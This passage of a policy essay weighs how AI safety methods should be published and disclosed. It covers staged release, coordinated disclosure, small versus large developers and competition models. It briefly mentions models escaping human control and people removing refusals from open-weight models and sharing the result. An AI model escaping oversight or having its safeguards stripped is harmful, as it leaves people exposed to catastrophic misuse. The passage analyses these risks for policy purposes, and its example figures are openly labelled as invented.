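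Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, describes several options for researchers. They can delay publication until a defence is ready, release weaker versions first and watch how people use them, or announce a release date in advance so that others can prepare. They can also publish an idea but share the code or model only with people they trust. The *Deep Ignorance* team similarly released its filter but withheld the filtered data.

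It is well-established practice in computer security to tell a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Partnership on AI points out that in AI it is often unclear whom to tell. Some attacks work on many models, so telling one model's maker may not be enough. Delaying publication also protects hosted models better than open-weight ones, because nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

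Sharing a safety method only with trusted people favours those with a known name or a university address, so small developers may be the last to get it. Partnership on AI warns that small organisations could struggle if every publication required a long internal review. It suggests quickly identifying low-risk work so that most papers aren't held up. Most everyday safeguards, such as a policy for a teenagers' chatbot, would probably qualify as low-risk.

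Stafford and colleagues' model gives another reason to delay some work. If a small safety improvement would tempt rivals to use a dangerous technology they had been avoiding, researchers might do better to wait until they can make it much safer. They could also make less powerful technology safer, so that it becomes a more attractive substitute. This reasoning doesn't apply to a product already in wide use. Withholding a better chatbot filter wouldn't persuade anyone to stop using chatbots, and it would leave existing users with a worse filter.

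### How much small developers matter

Small developers' share of everyday harm depends on how many people use their products and how often those products cause harm. Nobody seems to have good figures for this, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10,000 small products have 1,000 users each, and large companies' products have a billion users between them. The small products then have about 1 per cent of the users. If they cause ten times as much harm per user, they account for about 9 per cent of the harm. A method that halved their harm would reduce the total by less than 5 per cent, while cutting the large companies' harm by 10 per cent would reduce it by about 9 per cent.

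An average like this can hide serious harm to particular groups, such as the people shown in fake nude images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites these images as an example of harm that falls on outsiders, which gives the developer less reason to prevent it. A tutoring app used by a few thousand children may deserve more attention than its share of all users suggests.

Competition can improve safety against everyday harm. In Tsoy's model, a company with a safer product can win sales from its rivals, so competing companies generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. Publishing cheap safety methods could help here because many small companies would already have a reason to use them, unless accidents harm outsiders rather than customers.

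Catastrophic risk probably depends much more on a few large developers than on small ones, because a weak model can't do much to escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety affects the outcome, so a team with no chance of winning could adopt every published method without changing the risk. Publication would then reduce catastrophic risk mainly when leading labs adopt methods invented elsewhere. A university group's paper could matter a great deal even if no small company used it.

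One way small developers can still affect catastrophic risk is by catching up. Training a model almost as good as the best costs less than training the best one, so many more developers may later be able to build a capability that only three labs have today. Safety methods that those developers learn now could be useful then. But if published work also helps them catch up, it could bring more competitors into the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

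The second way is to remove the refusals from someone else's powerful open-weight model and share the result. Free guard models won't help much here, so a published method would have to build protection into the weights before the original developer released them, as pretraining filters are meant to. The large company that trained the model is therefore the developer that needs to adopt the method.
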